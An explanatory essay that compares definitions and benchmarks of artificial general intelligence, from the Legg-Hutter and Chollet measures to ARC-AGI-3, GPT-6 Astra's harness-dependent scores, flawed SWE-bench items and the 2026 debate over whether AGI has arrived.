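GPT-5 earned 29 of its 57 points on the three abilities closest to school subjects. It earned only 28 of the 70 points available on the other abilities. Newer models have replaced it, so its score does not describe the state of AI at the end of 2026.

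As *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) points out, psychologists outside AI set the underlying list, but whoever applies it still chooses the tests, the weights and how to combine the scores. These choices can change the total. For example, McGrew counts storing and retrieving long-term memories as one ability, and GPT-5 would have scored 61 if Hendrycks and colleagues had done the same. The rival index in *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) gives half the weight to sensing and movement, so a system with perfect reasoning and no body would get only half marks.

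### Reward in every possible environment

Legg and Hutter wanted a definition that did not start from human abilities. After reviewing many earlier attempts, they settled on this: "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments." They use "agent" in an older, wider sense, for anything that perceives and acts. At each step the agent chooses an action, and the environment returns an observation and a reward. The formal version is

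Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ).

π is the agent and μ is an environment. V is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment. K is the length in bits of the shortest program that generates the environment, and each extra bit halves the environment's weight in the sum. The sum covers every environment that a computer could simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1.

The weighting reflects Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the evidence. Most people asked to continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 say 10. But the formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also gives those first four terms, followed by 58. Legg and Hutter argue that intelligence tests already reward people for preferring the simpler rule. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports linking intelligence to good decisions in many environments, but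 rejects Occam's razor as a basis for the weights.

The weights also depend on the programming language used to measure K. Changing the language can lengthen a program by a fixed number of bits, which Legg and Hutter expect to be small for reasonable choices. But even ten extra bits would divide an environment's weight by 1,024. A practical test is also hard to build because, as Legg and Veness acknowledge in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011), a computer can approach the score in the limit but never calculate it exactly.

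### Efficiency at learning

Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, objects to scoring skill at all, because developers can "buy" any level of skill with enough training data or built-in knowledge. He measures how efficiently a system acquires new skills. In outline, and leaving out how he averages over different ways of teaching a task, the measure is

intelligence = average over tasks of (value × skill × generalisation difficulty) ÷ (priors + experience).

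Priors are whatever the system starts with that helps with the task, and experience is the relevant information it receives while learning. The evaluator sets the value of each task and, to measure human-like intelligence, would choose tasks that matter to people.

Generalisation difficulty is how far success on the test goes beyond what the training required. Let T be the shortest program that does as well as possible on the training examples, and S the shortest that reaches the required skill on the test. The difficulty is

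H(S | T) ÷ H(S),

where H(S) is the length of S and H(S | T) is the length of the shortest program that can produce S from T. If S is 1,000 bits long and T supplies all but 300 of them, the difficulty is 0.3. If T already passes the test, the difficulty is zero, and so is the credit for learning the task.

Chollet offers this as a useful definition for AI research, not as the only correct one. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a commentary in dialogue form, accepts that efficient learning is a sign of intelligence but doubts that the everyday idea of intelligence means only that.

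### Comparison with a population

In 2023 Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed two scales, one for performance and one for generality. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) summarises the performance levels. A "competent" system reaches the 50th percentile of skilled adults on most tasks, an "expert" one the 90th and a "virtuoso" one the 99th, while a "superhuman" system outperforms everyone. "Emerging" is the level below "competent", and the 2023 scheme places general systems from around 2024 there.

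On the other scale, a system is either narrow or general, and a general system must also be able to learn new skills. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) reports Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's objection that this makes generality all or nothing. They instead propose five grades, based on how many tasks a system masters and how varied those tasks are.

*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), also from Google DeepMind, replaces the two scales with a profile of ten faculties. Eight are basic: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (monitoring one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine the basic ones.

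Evaluators test the system on unpublished tasks for each of the ten faculties, then give the same tasks to a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. The system's score on each faculty is the percentage of these adults it outperforms. A score below the median on any faculty indicates a significant weakness. A system above the median on all ten matches at least half the sample on each, and one at the 99th percentile on all ten can match almost anyone. The framework's published profiles are hypothetical because good tests of learning, attention, metacognition and social cognition did not yet exist.

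### Economic value

OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". OpenAI and Microsoft have reportedly also defined it more simply, as AI that can generate $100 billion in profit. Hendrycks and colleagues object that the iPhone has earned billions without being intelligent. This decisively refutes the profit rule as a definition of intelligence, although two companies might still want their contract to use a figure that accountants can check.

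The charter's version is better because it at least compares machines with people across many kinds of work. But what it counts as general would change with the economy. If wages for translation collapsed, a system that could translate would count as less general, even though it had lost no ability.

Hendrycks and colleagues distinguish AGI from "replacement AI" and "recursive AI". Replacement AI does almost every task, including physical ones, better and more cheaply than people. Recursive AI can do all of AI research on its own and produce markedly better AI. In their view, either could arrive before or after AGI.

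### The five cases

The table applies each definition to the five cases, assuming the look-up table is large enough to cover everything in the test.

| Definition | Chess engine | Thousand programs | Look-up table | Current agent | Unschooled adult |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General factor *g* | no *g* of its own | no *g* of its own | no *g* of its own | no *g* of its own | has one, but tests may underrate it |
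| Legg and Hutter | very low | very low | equal to the agent it copies | unknown | unknown, but schooling matters little |
| Chollet | near zero | near zero | near zero | depends on how well it learns new tasks | high |
| Morris and colleagues | superhuman, but narrow | narrow, since it cannot learn | general | "emerging" in 2024 | below "competent" on many tasks |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | near 0 | high if its programs fit the tests | 100 | 57 for GPT-5 | at most 82 |
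| Burnell and colleagues | fails most faculties | fails on learning | passes | no published profile | probably below the median on some |
| OpenAI's charter | no | yes, if it covers most paid work | yes, if it covers most paid work | only if it outperforms people at most paid work | part of the human comparison |
| $100 billion in profit | only if it earns that much | only if it earns that much | only if it earns that much | only if it earns that much | no |

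#### The chess engine

Legg and Hutter compare the chess computer Deep Blue with a very crude learner that records the reward that follows each action and usually repeats the action with the highest reward. The learner scores higher because it can exploit simple patterns in almost any environment, whereas Deep Blue can only play chess.

Chess once looked like a good test of intelligence because, as Chollet points out, nobody is born knowing the game. A person who plays well must have learned it, and could have used the same ability to learn many other things. Deep Blue's skill came from its programmers, so it is evidence of their intelligence.

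#### The bundle

A bundle of a thousand specialised programs shows the difference between breadth and efficiency at learning. It has far more skills than any person, but a programmer has to write program number 1,001. On Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's scale, its score would rise with every new kind of task it mastered. For Chollet, a thousand finished programs are no better than one, because none of them learns. Legg and Hutter's measure gives a similar result because it gives less weight to tasks that take longer to describe. If each of the thousand specialities takes at least 100 bits to describe, together they add less than one part in 10^27 to the bundle's score.

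Some researchers have taken seriously the idea that the mind is such a bundle. Chollet traces this view to Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research, who in 1968 defined AI as the science of making machines do things that would require intelligence if people did them. A large enough bundle meets that definition but not the rival one Chollet takes from John McCarthy, another founder, which requires machines to do tasks they have never seen and nobody has prepared them for.

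McCarthy's version fits the word "general" better. Legg and Hutter describe a machine that contains only algorithms for answering common IQ questions. It might get a respectable IQ yet be next to useless at anything else. Adding more programs would let the machine do more tasks, but it would still be limited to the tasks those programs cover.

#### The look-up table

Block's machine is harder to exclude, because its table already contains a reply to every possible request. If someone teaches it a new card game during the conversation, the table contains the replies that a quick learner would have given. Any definition based only on behaviour must include it. Burnell and colleagues deliberately measure what a system can do, not how it does it, as do Morris and colleagues. Legg and Hutter define an agent as a rule that links each history to an action, so a complete table of a brilliant learner's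 actions gets the same score as the learner.

Nobody could build Block's lookup table. If the other speaker has only ten possible remarks at each of a hundred turns, the table needs entries for 10^100 conversations, while the observable universe contains roughly 10^80 atoms. Anything that passes a long and varied test in practice must therefore work out at least some of its answers. Behaviour can still be good evidence of intelligence, even if Block is right that the two are not the same. Chollet's definition handles the case best. It gives the table no credit, however good its replies, because the table's priors contain every solution and leave it nothing to learn.

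#### The unschooled adult

Someone who cannot read loses all 10 of the points Hendrycks and colleagues give for reading and writing. If this person also knows arithmetic but no algebra, geometry, probability or calculus, they lose another 8. Even with full marks for everything else, including history and science, they score 82 out of 100. They fall short because Hendrycks and colleagues chose a well-educated adult as the standard, which is reasonable for judging whether a machine could take over educated work, but less so for judging intelligence.

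Legg and Hutter note that most intelligence tests are static, meaning they measure what a person already knows and can do. In a dynamic test, the person works through a series of problems, gets feedback after each attempt and is scored on how quickly they improve. Legg and Hutter say that if intelligence is defined by the capacity to learn, it would be a mistake to call someone unintelligent for lack of schooling.

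#### The current agent

GPT-5 has most of the knowledge taught in school but stores no new memories, while the unschooled adult has little schooling but learns every day. Averaging scores over ten abilities hides this difference, whereas Chollet's definition focuses on it.

Chollet's definition is also hard to apply to an agent, because he distinguishes the system that learns from the skill program it produces. In his example, the procedure that trains a neural network on a game is the intelligent system, and the finished network is only its product. On that reading, the intelligence behind a language model belongs to its training procedure, which needs far more text than any person reads. But a finished model can also pick up a new task from a few examples in its prompt, so one can treat it as a learner too. Its training then counts as priors instead of experience. Chollet's measure divides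 by both, so a model gets little credit for learning a "new" task that its training had largely covered.

### Average score or weakest ability

Hendrycks and colleagues warn that their total score can mislead, because a system could score 90 and still be unable to store memories, which they describe as a form of amnesia. *From Checklists to Clusters* (Reynolds, 2025) makes the same criticism of equal weights, under which a system that scores 90 per cent on speed earns 9 points whatever its memory score.

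The simplest alternative is to use the lowest score. A less strict one is the geometric mean, which for ten abilities means multiplying the scores and taking the tenth root. Here are GPT-5's scores, as percentages of the points available for each ability, next to those of two imaginary systems. The first is GPT-5 with its score for storing memories set to 30 per cent, a change Fourati (2025) also considers in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*. The second scores 57 per cent on everything.

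| Rule | GPT-5 | GPT-5 with 30% for storage | 57% on everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 57 | 60 | 57 |
| Geometric mean | 0 | 54 | 57 |
| Lowest score | 0 | 30 | 57 |

If 50 were the pass mark, all three systems would pass on the average, two on the geometric mean and one on the lowest score. The average and the geometric mean also show very different amounts of progress. Giving GPT-5 a modest memory raises its average by only 3 points but its geometric mean by 54.

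Fourati prefers a compromise that averages the results of many rules, from lenient to strict, and gives GPT-5 a score of 24. But this score is fragile. To avoid a geometric mean of exactly zero, he replaces the zero for storage with a tiny positive number and gets 16, starting from a slightly higher total of 58. Because the geometric mean takes a tenth root, a replacement a thousand times larger, still far too small for any test to detect, would have doubled that result.

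*The Geometry of Benchmarks* (2025) proposes an index that takes the worst result within each family of abilities and sets a separate threshold for every family. This avoids reducing the profile to one number, but somebody still has to choose the families. A rule based on the lowest score would also deny that blind people have general intelligence, because they score zero on most tests of vision. Burnell and colleagues accept that a system may not need every sense to behave intelligently.

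The right rule depends on whether other abilities can make up for the missing one. A blind lawyer can listen to documents, but a lawyer who forgot every client overnight could not run a case that lasts months, however good their writing. A strict rule on memory therefore makes sense for long projects, while a memory score of zero hardly matters for answering isolated questions.

### The model alone or with its tools

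An agent can make up for poor memory by keeping notes, as a forgetful lawyer could. A model can also hold a whole set of documents in its prompt in place of long-term memory, or search the web for facts that it would otherwise get wrong. Hendrycks and colleagues call such workarounds "capability contortions" and argue that they create a brittle illusion of generality. Very long prompts, they say, are expensive and fail on work that builds up context over days or weeks.

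Burnell and colleagues would still test the whole system, including its built-in tools, because companies often do not disclose how their products work and a bare model's results would not predict how the product behaves. They admit that the same model then seems more intelligent when the software around it improves, as if a person became cleverer by picking up a calculator. A test of historical memory also becomes a test of web search if the system can look up the answers. They recommend giving the human participants the same tools.

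Duraisamy's blog post *Artificial [jagged/operational] General Intelligence is here* argues that we should assess the whole system because the largest gains often come from the software around the model. He and Burnell and colleagues are right if the aim is to predict what agents will do in the world, but testing the model with and without each tool is more useful for finding out why an agent fails.

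Tools make an agent more like a bundle of expert programs. An agent that calls a calculator, a search engine and a chess program works partly by choosing which program to run. Unlike the bundle, some agents can also write and test new programs themselves. How well they do this on unfamiliar problems is better evidence of their generality than the number of tools they already have.

### A typical person or the best expert

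The standard of comparison can matter as much as the scoring rule. One of the definitions collected in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) requires AI to perform all human cognitive skills better than the smartest humans. No human meets that standard, and it is hard to distinguish from superintelligence. Marcus's definition in the same paper requires only flexibility, resourcefulness and reliability comparable to human intelligence.

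Duraisamy reports that Eddy Chen and three colleagues made this point in *Nature* early in 2026. They ask which human we mean when we say AGI must do almost everything that humans can do, since no one person has the abilities of all the best experts. They conclude that, by reasonable standards, human-level machine intelligence has already arrived.

Even an ordinary standard can be too strict if it applies to every ability at once. Burnell and colleagues' second profile requires a system to score above the median on all ten faculties. If the faculties were unrelated, only one person in 1,024 would meet this standard. They are probably related, as *g* suggests. If every pair correlated at 0.5 and the scores followed a bell curve, one person in 11 would meet it. Most of the human sample would still have at least one "significant" weakness, so scoring below the median on one faculty cannot show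 that a system lacks general intelligence. A lower threshold for each faculty, such as the tenth percentile, would describe ordinary people better.

Chen and colleagues are therefore right to reject the composite expert as the standard. But that is not enough to support their conclusion, because GPT-5 scored zero on an ability that even ordinary people have, which is remembering on Tuesday what a colleague explained on Monday.

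## What tests of general intelligence show

Claims that AI has become general usually rest on test scores. A score supports such a claim only if the test measures general intelligence rather than something that tends to accompany it. Psychologists call this construct validity, a term that Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl made standard in 1955.

Nobody can observe intelligence directly, so a test's designers have to infer it from how people perform. The inference fails if the test leaves out an important part of the ability, as a written driving exam leaves out steering. It also fails if the score depends on something irrelevant, as a mathematics exam in very small print depends on eyesight. Consistent results don't rule out these faults, since a short-sighted candidate would get the same poor mark every time.

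A test that works for people may not work for machines. Someone who passes a law exam can almost certainly also remember last week's meeting and notice that a client is upset, so the examiners don't need to test for these abilities. They can't assume that a machine that passes also has them.

### The Turing test

In 1950 Alan Turing proposed a game in which a questioner exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine, then tries to identify the person. He meant it to replace the question of whether machines can think, which he considered too meaningless to discuss. He expected that by about 2000 an average questioner would be right no more than 70 per cent of the time after five minutes of questioning.

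Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen of the University of California, San Diego, ran this version of the game in 2025. Questioners took OpenAI's GPT-4.5 for the human 73 per cent of the time when the researchers had told it to play an introverted young person who uses slang. Without that instruction, the figure was 36 per cent. Questioners took ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot that mostly rephrases the user's words as questions, for the human 23 per cent of the time.

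GPT-4.5 easily passed Turing's mark, but the result is poor evidence of intelligence. An instruction about slang doubled the same model's score. A perfect imitation of a person would score 50 per cent, so a score of 73 per cent means the questioners found the machine more convincing than the real people. The neuroscientist Anil Seth told Live Science that the game "is a test of human gullibility rather than machine intelligence", and that its standard moves as what convinces people changes. ELIZA's score supports his view. The game does measure how well a system can pass for a person in a short chat, which matters for fraud.

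### Humanity's Last Exam

By early 2025 the leading models scored close to full marks on many academic tests. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, and the company Scale AI responded with Humanity's Last Exam, a test of about 2,500 doctoral-level questions. One question is how many paired tendons a small bone in a hummingbird's tail supports, and another requires translating an ancient Palmyrene inscription. A high score was meant to show expert knowledge and reasoning on questions with definite answers.

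GPT-4o, a leading model of 2024, got about 3 per cent. Its score was low partly because the organisers kept only questions that the leading models of the time got wrong. A later model could therefore gain points just by making different mistakes. In November 2025, Google reported a score of 37.5 per cent for Gemini 3 Pro without tools.

According to Live Science, experts think an AI must ace the exam to qualify as AGI. That requirement is hard to accept if AGI means matching people, since no single person could ace the exam. The answer key was also unreliable. FutureHouse, a research nonprofit, estimated in 2025 that published research contradicted the official answers to 29 per cent of the chemistry and biology questions it examined. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that combines test results into an index, replaced the exam in October with a refined version of 1,000 questions, half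 on reasoning and half on knowledge.

### Puzzles with a new rule every time

François Chollet's ARC-AGI tests are meant to make stored knowledge much less useful. They grew out of his definition of intelligence as efficiency at learning new skills. In a typical task from the first two versions, the taker sees pairs of coloured grids. The left-hand grid might contain several shapes and the right-hand grid only the largest. The taker then gets a new grid and has to produce the matching output, cell by cell. Cognizant's *Small AI Model Reaches 76% on ARC-AGI 1* (2026) explains that a task usually has two to six example pairs, and that the next task has a different rule.

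Two people who tried the private tasks of ARC-AGI-1 scored 97 and 98 per cent, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the technical report on the 2025 competition. GPT-4o scored about 5 per cent in 2024, but OpenAI's o3 reached 87.5 per cent that December, using a great deal of computing power.

ARC-AGI-2 followed in March 2025 with harder rules. At its launch, ARC Prize (2025), the foundation that runs the tests, said that each task had been solved by at least two people within two attempts. The average score for the human panel was 60 per cent, as eWeek reported, though the result is often shortened to "humans score 100 per cent". By that shorthand, a model that scored 61 per cent would seem to be 39 points behind humans, even though it had beaten the average tester. OpenAI's o1-pro scored 1 per cent. The best entry in the 2025 competition, which restricts computing power, reached 24 per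 cent.

| Test | Human result | An early AI score | Best AI score by 20 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 (2019) | 97% and 98% for two testers | 5% (GPT-4o) | 98.5% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (March 2025) | 60% on average | 1% (o1-pro) | 95.8% |
| ARC-AGI-3 (March 2026) | about 48% on average (OpenAI's estimate for the public games) | 0.5% (Claude Opus 4.6) | 100% |

The best scores come from ARC Prize's *Results*.

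A high score on ARC-AGI-1 does not require general intelligence. Cognizant trained a tiny model, with 75 million parameters, on nothing but ARC data. Training it and solving roughly 76 per cent of the public evaluation tasks took about four hours on a single chip. The model cannot do anything except ARC tasks, and it scored only about 17 per cent on ARC-AGI-2. Much of the intelligence behind its results came from its designers, who built the two-dimensional layout of the grids into the model and trained it on many altered copies of the examples.

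### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaces the grids with 135 small turn-based games. Nobody tells the player the rules, the controls or the goal. In one game, a maze with guards and moving patrols, a newcomer has to press keys to find out what moves, work out that the patrols matter, guess what counts as winning and then plan a route.

The score depends on how few actions the player needs. According to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*, the launch rules compared each system with the second-best of ten people playing for the first time:

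score on a level = (human's actions ÷ system's actions)², up to a maximum of 1.

If the reference player needs 10 actions, a system that needs 20 gets 25 per cent and one that needs 100 gets 1 per cent. Because the ratio is squared, trial and error lowers scores sharply, for people as well as machines. Later levels count for more. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the game logs that the average human tester would score 48 per cent on the public games. A player would get that score by taking about 44 per cent more actions than the reference player on every level. The common statement that humans score 100 per cent is therefore true only in the sense that people have completed every game.

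At launch, the best model scored 0.37 per cent. In April, ARC Prize revised the best score to 0.5 per cent, with a new figure for Claude Opus 4.6. Alberto, in *OpenAI GPT-5.6*, reports later scores of 0.43 per cent for GPT-5.5, 1.5 per cent for Claude Opus 4.8 and 7.8 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2 per cent in July.

### GPT-6 Astra's two scores

On 3 September 2026 ARC Prize reported that OpenAI's new model, GPT-6 Astra, scored 62.7 per cent on a set of unpublished games with one harness and 99.9 per cent on the same games with another.

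The difference is in what the model can remember between moves. The Standard harness lets the model carry forward notes that it chooses to write. The Provider Adapter also preserves its hidden reasoning from one move to the next. When the record gets too long, the adapter uses compaction, which replaces older material with a summary. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the results and costs at several levels of reasoning effort:

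| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard harness | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost, Standard harness | Cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,098 | $17,332 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,705 | $18,817 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,166 | $21,298 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,791 | $23,457 |

The two headline figures come from different rows. The adapter adds 36 points at maximum effort and 45 at high effort. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra scored 34 points higher in the adapter with no reasoning effort than in the Standard harness at maximum effort.

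Astra scored 62.7 per cent when it played through the same plain interface as its rivals and had to decide for itself what to write down. It scored 99.9 per cent with the memory features that OpenAI designed for it. Many reports compared the 99.9 with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8, which came from the Standard harness. TNW made this mistake and later corrected it. The like-for-like rise, from 7.8 to 62.7 per cent in about two months, is still remarkable.

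ARC Prize also compared Astra with the median player who completed each level, an easier standard than the second-best player. In the adapter, Astra needed fewer actions than the median player on 96 per cent of levels. ARC Prize says it had expected people to remain more efficient than machines in this way.

The comparison counts only moves in the game. Chollet's own measure also divides by the prior knowledge and experience a system brings to the task, and Astra's training may have included far more games than any tester has played. The count also leaves out thinking time and money. Even if the test had used all 135 games, the 99.9 per cent run would have cost about $139 a game, while ARC Prize paid its human testers about $13 for each game they attempted.

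### Whether memory management is cheating

A model's score can reflect human problem-solving built into its harness. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* lists a demonstration in which the foundation built as much human knowledge as it could into a harness, which scored 95.3 per cent on the public games. With a hand-made harness, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1 per cent on a familiar game and zero on an unfamiliar one in tests with Duke University. The harness relied on a human solution to the first game, and that solution did not transfer to the second.

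OpenAI's settings, by contrast, contain no information about the games. When OpenAI investigated GPT-5.6 Sol's poor result in July, it found that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest messages once the record passed 175,000 characters. The model could see its past moves and some brief notes but not the plans behind them, so it had to work out the game again at each turn. With retained reasoning and compaction, its score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent, and it produced a sixth as much text. OpenAI trains its models with these features and uses them in its products.

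ARC Prize defends the plain harness by arguing that a future AGI should be able to solve the games with it, and that a common interface keeps comparisons between companies fair. Chollet still accepted general-purpose settings that are available to all users and weren't developed for the test, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. He asked only that companies clearly report the settings and the cost.

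That seems the right place to draw the line, because the human testers remembered their plans from one move to the next, and a harness that deletes a model's plans gives it a handicap that no person had. On this view the adapter is part of the system, and 99.9 per cent is the fairer figure for what an Astra user would get. The Standard score is still better for comparing models.

But the result required a good model as well as good memory. In May ARC Prize tried the public games with OpenClaw, a general agent harness with memory and the ability to run code, and got 5.2 per cent. The makers of Strands Agents, another general harness, say that it raised Opus 5 from 30.16 to 99.95 per cent. If that claim holds up, Opus 5, released in July, already had most of the ability that did not show up in tests with the Standard harness.

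### Why ARC Prize did not call it AGI

ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. When it launched ARC-AGI-3, before it had seen Astra's result, it said that a perfect score would not prove that a system had reached this level. The test's games have fixed rules, definite goals and no element of chance. Jobs and research projects often involve chance and lack fixed rules and definite goals, and much of the difficulty lies in deciding what the goal should be. ARC Prize still called the result "a major milestone worth celebrating" and said that Astra had met the standard the test was built to set.

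Other companies soon caught up. By mid-November ARC Prize listed scores of 97.72 per cent for Claude Fable 5.2, 99.09 for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 100 for OpenAI's GPT-6.2. Its summary gives one score per model without naming the harness, so these scores can't safely be compared with Astra's 62.7.

The same list shows that success on one version can be a poor guide to performance on the next. Inkling 2 Small, from the company Thinking Machines, scored 81.7 per cent on the grids of ARC-AGI-2 and 2.55 per cent on the games of ARC-AGI-3. DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash 1017 scored 78.1 and 5.81 per cent. Both did better on the grids than the average human tester. If the grids had measured general intelligence, these models should not have scored so low on the games.

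In September, ARC Prize was still exploring what to test next, including open-ended innovation and whether AI can improve itself. In *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, Case and Danger already use the name ARC-AGI-4 for a test of open-ended innovation.

### What a rapid rise can mean

Researchers call a test saturated when the best systems score so close to the maximum that it no longer separates them. ARC-AGI-3 reached that point within about six months. A rise like this can have four causes, which may also work together:

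| Cause | Evidence that would point to it |
|---|---|
| Real generality | Similar gains on private tests of other kinds, written by other people |
| Targeted training | Gains that shrink when the puzzles become less familiar |
| Leaked questions | Much better results on published questions than on new ones of equal difficulty |
| A poor test | Wrong answers in the key, or high scores from very narrow systems |

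#### Targeted training

Opus 5 was the first Claude model Anthropic developed after the format of ARC-AGI-3 became public. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* suggests that Anthropic may have trained it on similar puzzles, though not necessarily on the test's own. One check is Witness, Guanghan Ning's private set of puzzle games, on which Opus 5 improved over Opus 4.8 far less than it did on ARC-AGI-3. In a puzzle with common mechanics, Opus 5 stated the hidden rules before making a move, but it did worse than Opus 4.8 when a game combined rules in a less familiar way.

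Ning says the pattern is consistent with training on this type of game, but that it cannot show what data Anthropic used. The result is also for Opus 5, not Astra. Training on similar games is not cheating, and people also get better at puzzles by practising. But if such training explains most of the gain, the score is evidence of skill at small puzzle games and much weaker evidence of a general ability to learn.

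#### Leaked questions

ARC Prize reports leading scores only on tasks it has not published. It keeps one set fully private. The other, which it uses for commercial models, is "semi-private" because the games must pass through a company's servers while its model plays them. There is no evidence that anyone has trained on these games, and because the tasks are unpublished, simple memorisation is unlikely to explain Astra's score.

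Other testers have become more careful. Since October, 60 per cent of the Artificial Analysis index has come from tests with private questions or answers. In the new version, the best model's lead over the best "open-weights" model (one whose files anyone can download) grew from 3 points to 12. This could be because the makers of open models had trained more heavily for public tests. But Artificial Analysis changed the subject matter at the same time, and the new tasks may need abilities in which closed models were already ahead.

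#### Faulty questions

The clearest evidence of bad questions comes from coding tests. SWE-bench gives a model a real software project and a description of a bug, then runs hidden tests on the model's fix. A high score was supposed to show that AI could do a programmer's everyday work. In 2024 OpenAI had 93 programmers check 1,699 of the problems, and it discarded 68 per cent for vague descriptions, unfair tests or other faults. The 500 problems it kept became SWE-bench Verified, which was for a time the leading test of coding ability.

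In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of this cleaned-up version too. It examined the 138 problems that models most often failed and found that at least 59.4 per cent of them, about 82 problems or 16 per cent of the whole set, had tests that reject correct solutions. OpenAI also found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training, and said the benchmark no longer measured coding ability well.

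The two faults together make a high score hard to interpret. A programmer who fixed every bug correctly could still fail many of those 82 problems, because the tests check for details that the description never mentions. A model trained on the official solution could reproduce those details. Near the top of the scale, a higher score could therefore mean that a model has memorised more of the answers. Artificial Analysis now uses Cognition's FrontierCode 2.0, a private test that assesses whether a project's maintainers would accept the change. This avoids rejecting a good solution for an arbitrary reason, but it introduces human judgement.

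The evidence from ARC-AGI-3 fits a mixture of practice and real learning. Companies have had the format and 25 public games to work with since March, but a model still has to discover the rules of each hidden game while playing it. The leading systems can now do this about as efficiently as ordinary people in small games with fixed rules. This kind of test cannot show whether they could do it in a workplace.

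### Ten tasks in a bet

Gary Marcus prefers tasks that people already value. Around the start of 2025 he made a bet with Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, about what AI would be able to do by the end of 2027. The ten tasks are:

1. follow a new film, including its plot twists and jokes, and answer questions about it
2. do the same for a new novel
3. write engaging short biographies without inventing facts
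4. learn almost any new video game within minutes or hours
5. write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases
6. write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain description
7. write books good enough for a Pulitzer Prize
8. write screenplays good enough for an Oscar
9. make scientific discoveries worthy of a Nobel Prize
10. turn published mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check

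Brundage wins if AI can do eight of the tasks. He gave Marcus odds of ten to one, staking $20,000 for charity against Marcus's $2,000. Only seven of the tasks can be done without prize-winning work, so AI would have to produce at least one book, screenplay or discovery of that standard, which hardly any human could do.

In July 2026 Marcus wrote that current AI could do "no more than two" of the ten. This was his own count as a party to the bet, not a ruling by its judges, and he made it before Astra's release. The evidence on video games has become much stronger since then. OpenAI had already pointed to GPT-5.6 Sol beating a daily challenge in *Slay the Spire 2*, a game released after the model's training data ended, and Astra then learned ARC Prize's hidden games. But all of these games are turn-based, and the bet covers almost any game, which would include fast ones that leave no time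 to reason between moves.

Tasks like these have no answer key to leak and no fixed format to practise, so AI systems are unlikely to reach top scores on them by accident. But somebody has to decide what counts as success. Graders can look up every case that a legal brief cites, but they will have much more trouble agreeing on whether a screenplay deserves an Oscar, or establishing that 10,000 lines of code contain no bugs.

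## What cognitive scientists say general intelligence requires

Anyone designing a test of general intelligence must first decide what it consists of, and people who study minds disagree about that. Some think current AI systems already have it, while others say they lack a necessary ability, such as lasting memory or a grasp of cause and effect. Several well-known researchers deny that general intelligence exists, even in people.

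### The case that it has already arrived

In the *Nature* comment of February 2026, Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks, whose fields range from philosophy and linguistics to machine learning, claimed that human-level machine intelligence had already arrived. Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig had made a similar claim in a 2023 Noema essay, *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here*. They compared the models of that time with ENIAC, the 1945 computer, which was slow and unreliable by later standards but already general-purpose.

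Chen and colleagues ask for breadth and depth. Breadth means ability in several domains, such as mathematics, language, science, practical reasoning and creative work. Depth means doing well in them and not just superficially, as Erika Johnson explains in an account for the University of California. They do not ask for perfection or for mastery of every task, since no person has either. Nor does a general intelligence have to work like a human brain or surpass people. They then sort the evidence into three levels:

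1. At the Turing-test level, a system has basic literacy and can hold an adequate conversation.
2. At the expert level, it wins gold medals at academic olympiads, solves doctoral-level problems in several fields, and reasons competently about creative and practical matters.
3. At the superhuman level, it makes revolutionary scientific discoveries.

They say that the leading models had reached the first two levels. Few humans reach the third, so they don't require it of machines.

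The argument is essentially an appeal to consistency. Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* quotes the four as saying that we don't look inside other people's heads to check that they understand. We judge by conversation and problem-solving, and we credit people with general intelligence on much weaker evidence than we have from the models.

But an olympiad medal or a pass in a law exam is better evidence of general ability in a person than in a machine. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell (2026) points out in *Jagged Intelligence* that AI does very well on some problems and fails surprisingly on others like them. She quotes Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, who said in 2025 that the models "generalize dramatically worse than people". Chen and colleagues are right that general intelligence does not require perfection, but we have to test a machine's breadth one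 domain at a time.

### The published replies

Readers of Daily Nous, a news site for philosophers, raised several objections. Tim Maudlin began with a look-up table like Block's. He does not think it is biased to judge a machine and a person differently when they give the same answers. A shopper can safely identify fruit at a glance, but not after learning that many people make convincing fakes. Maudlin says that knowing an answer came from an unaided human brain is likewise relevant evidence about whether intelligence produced it.

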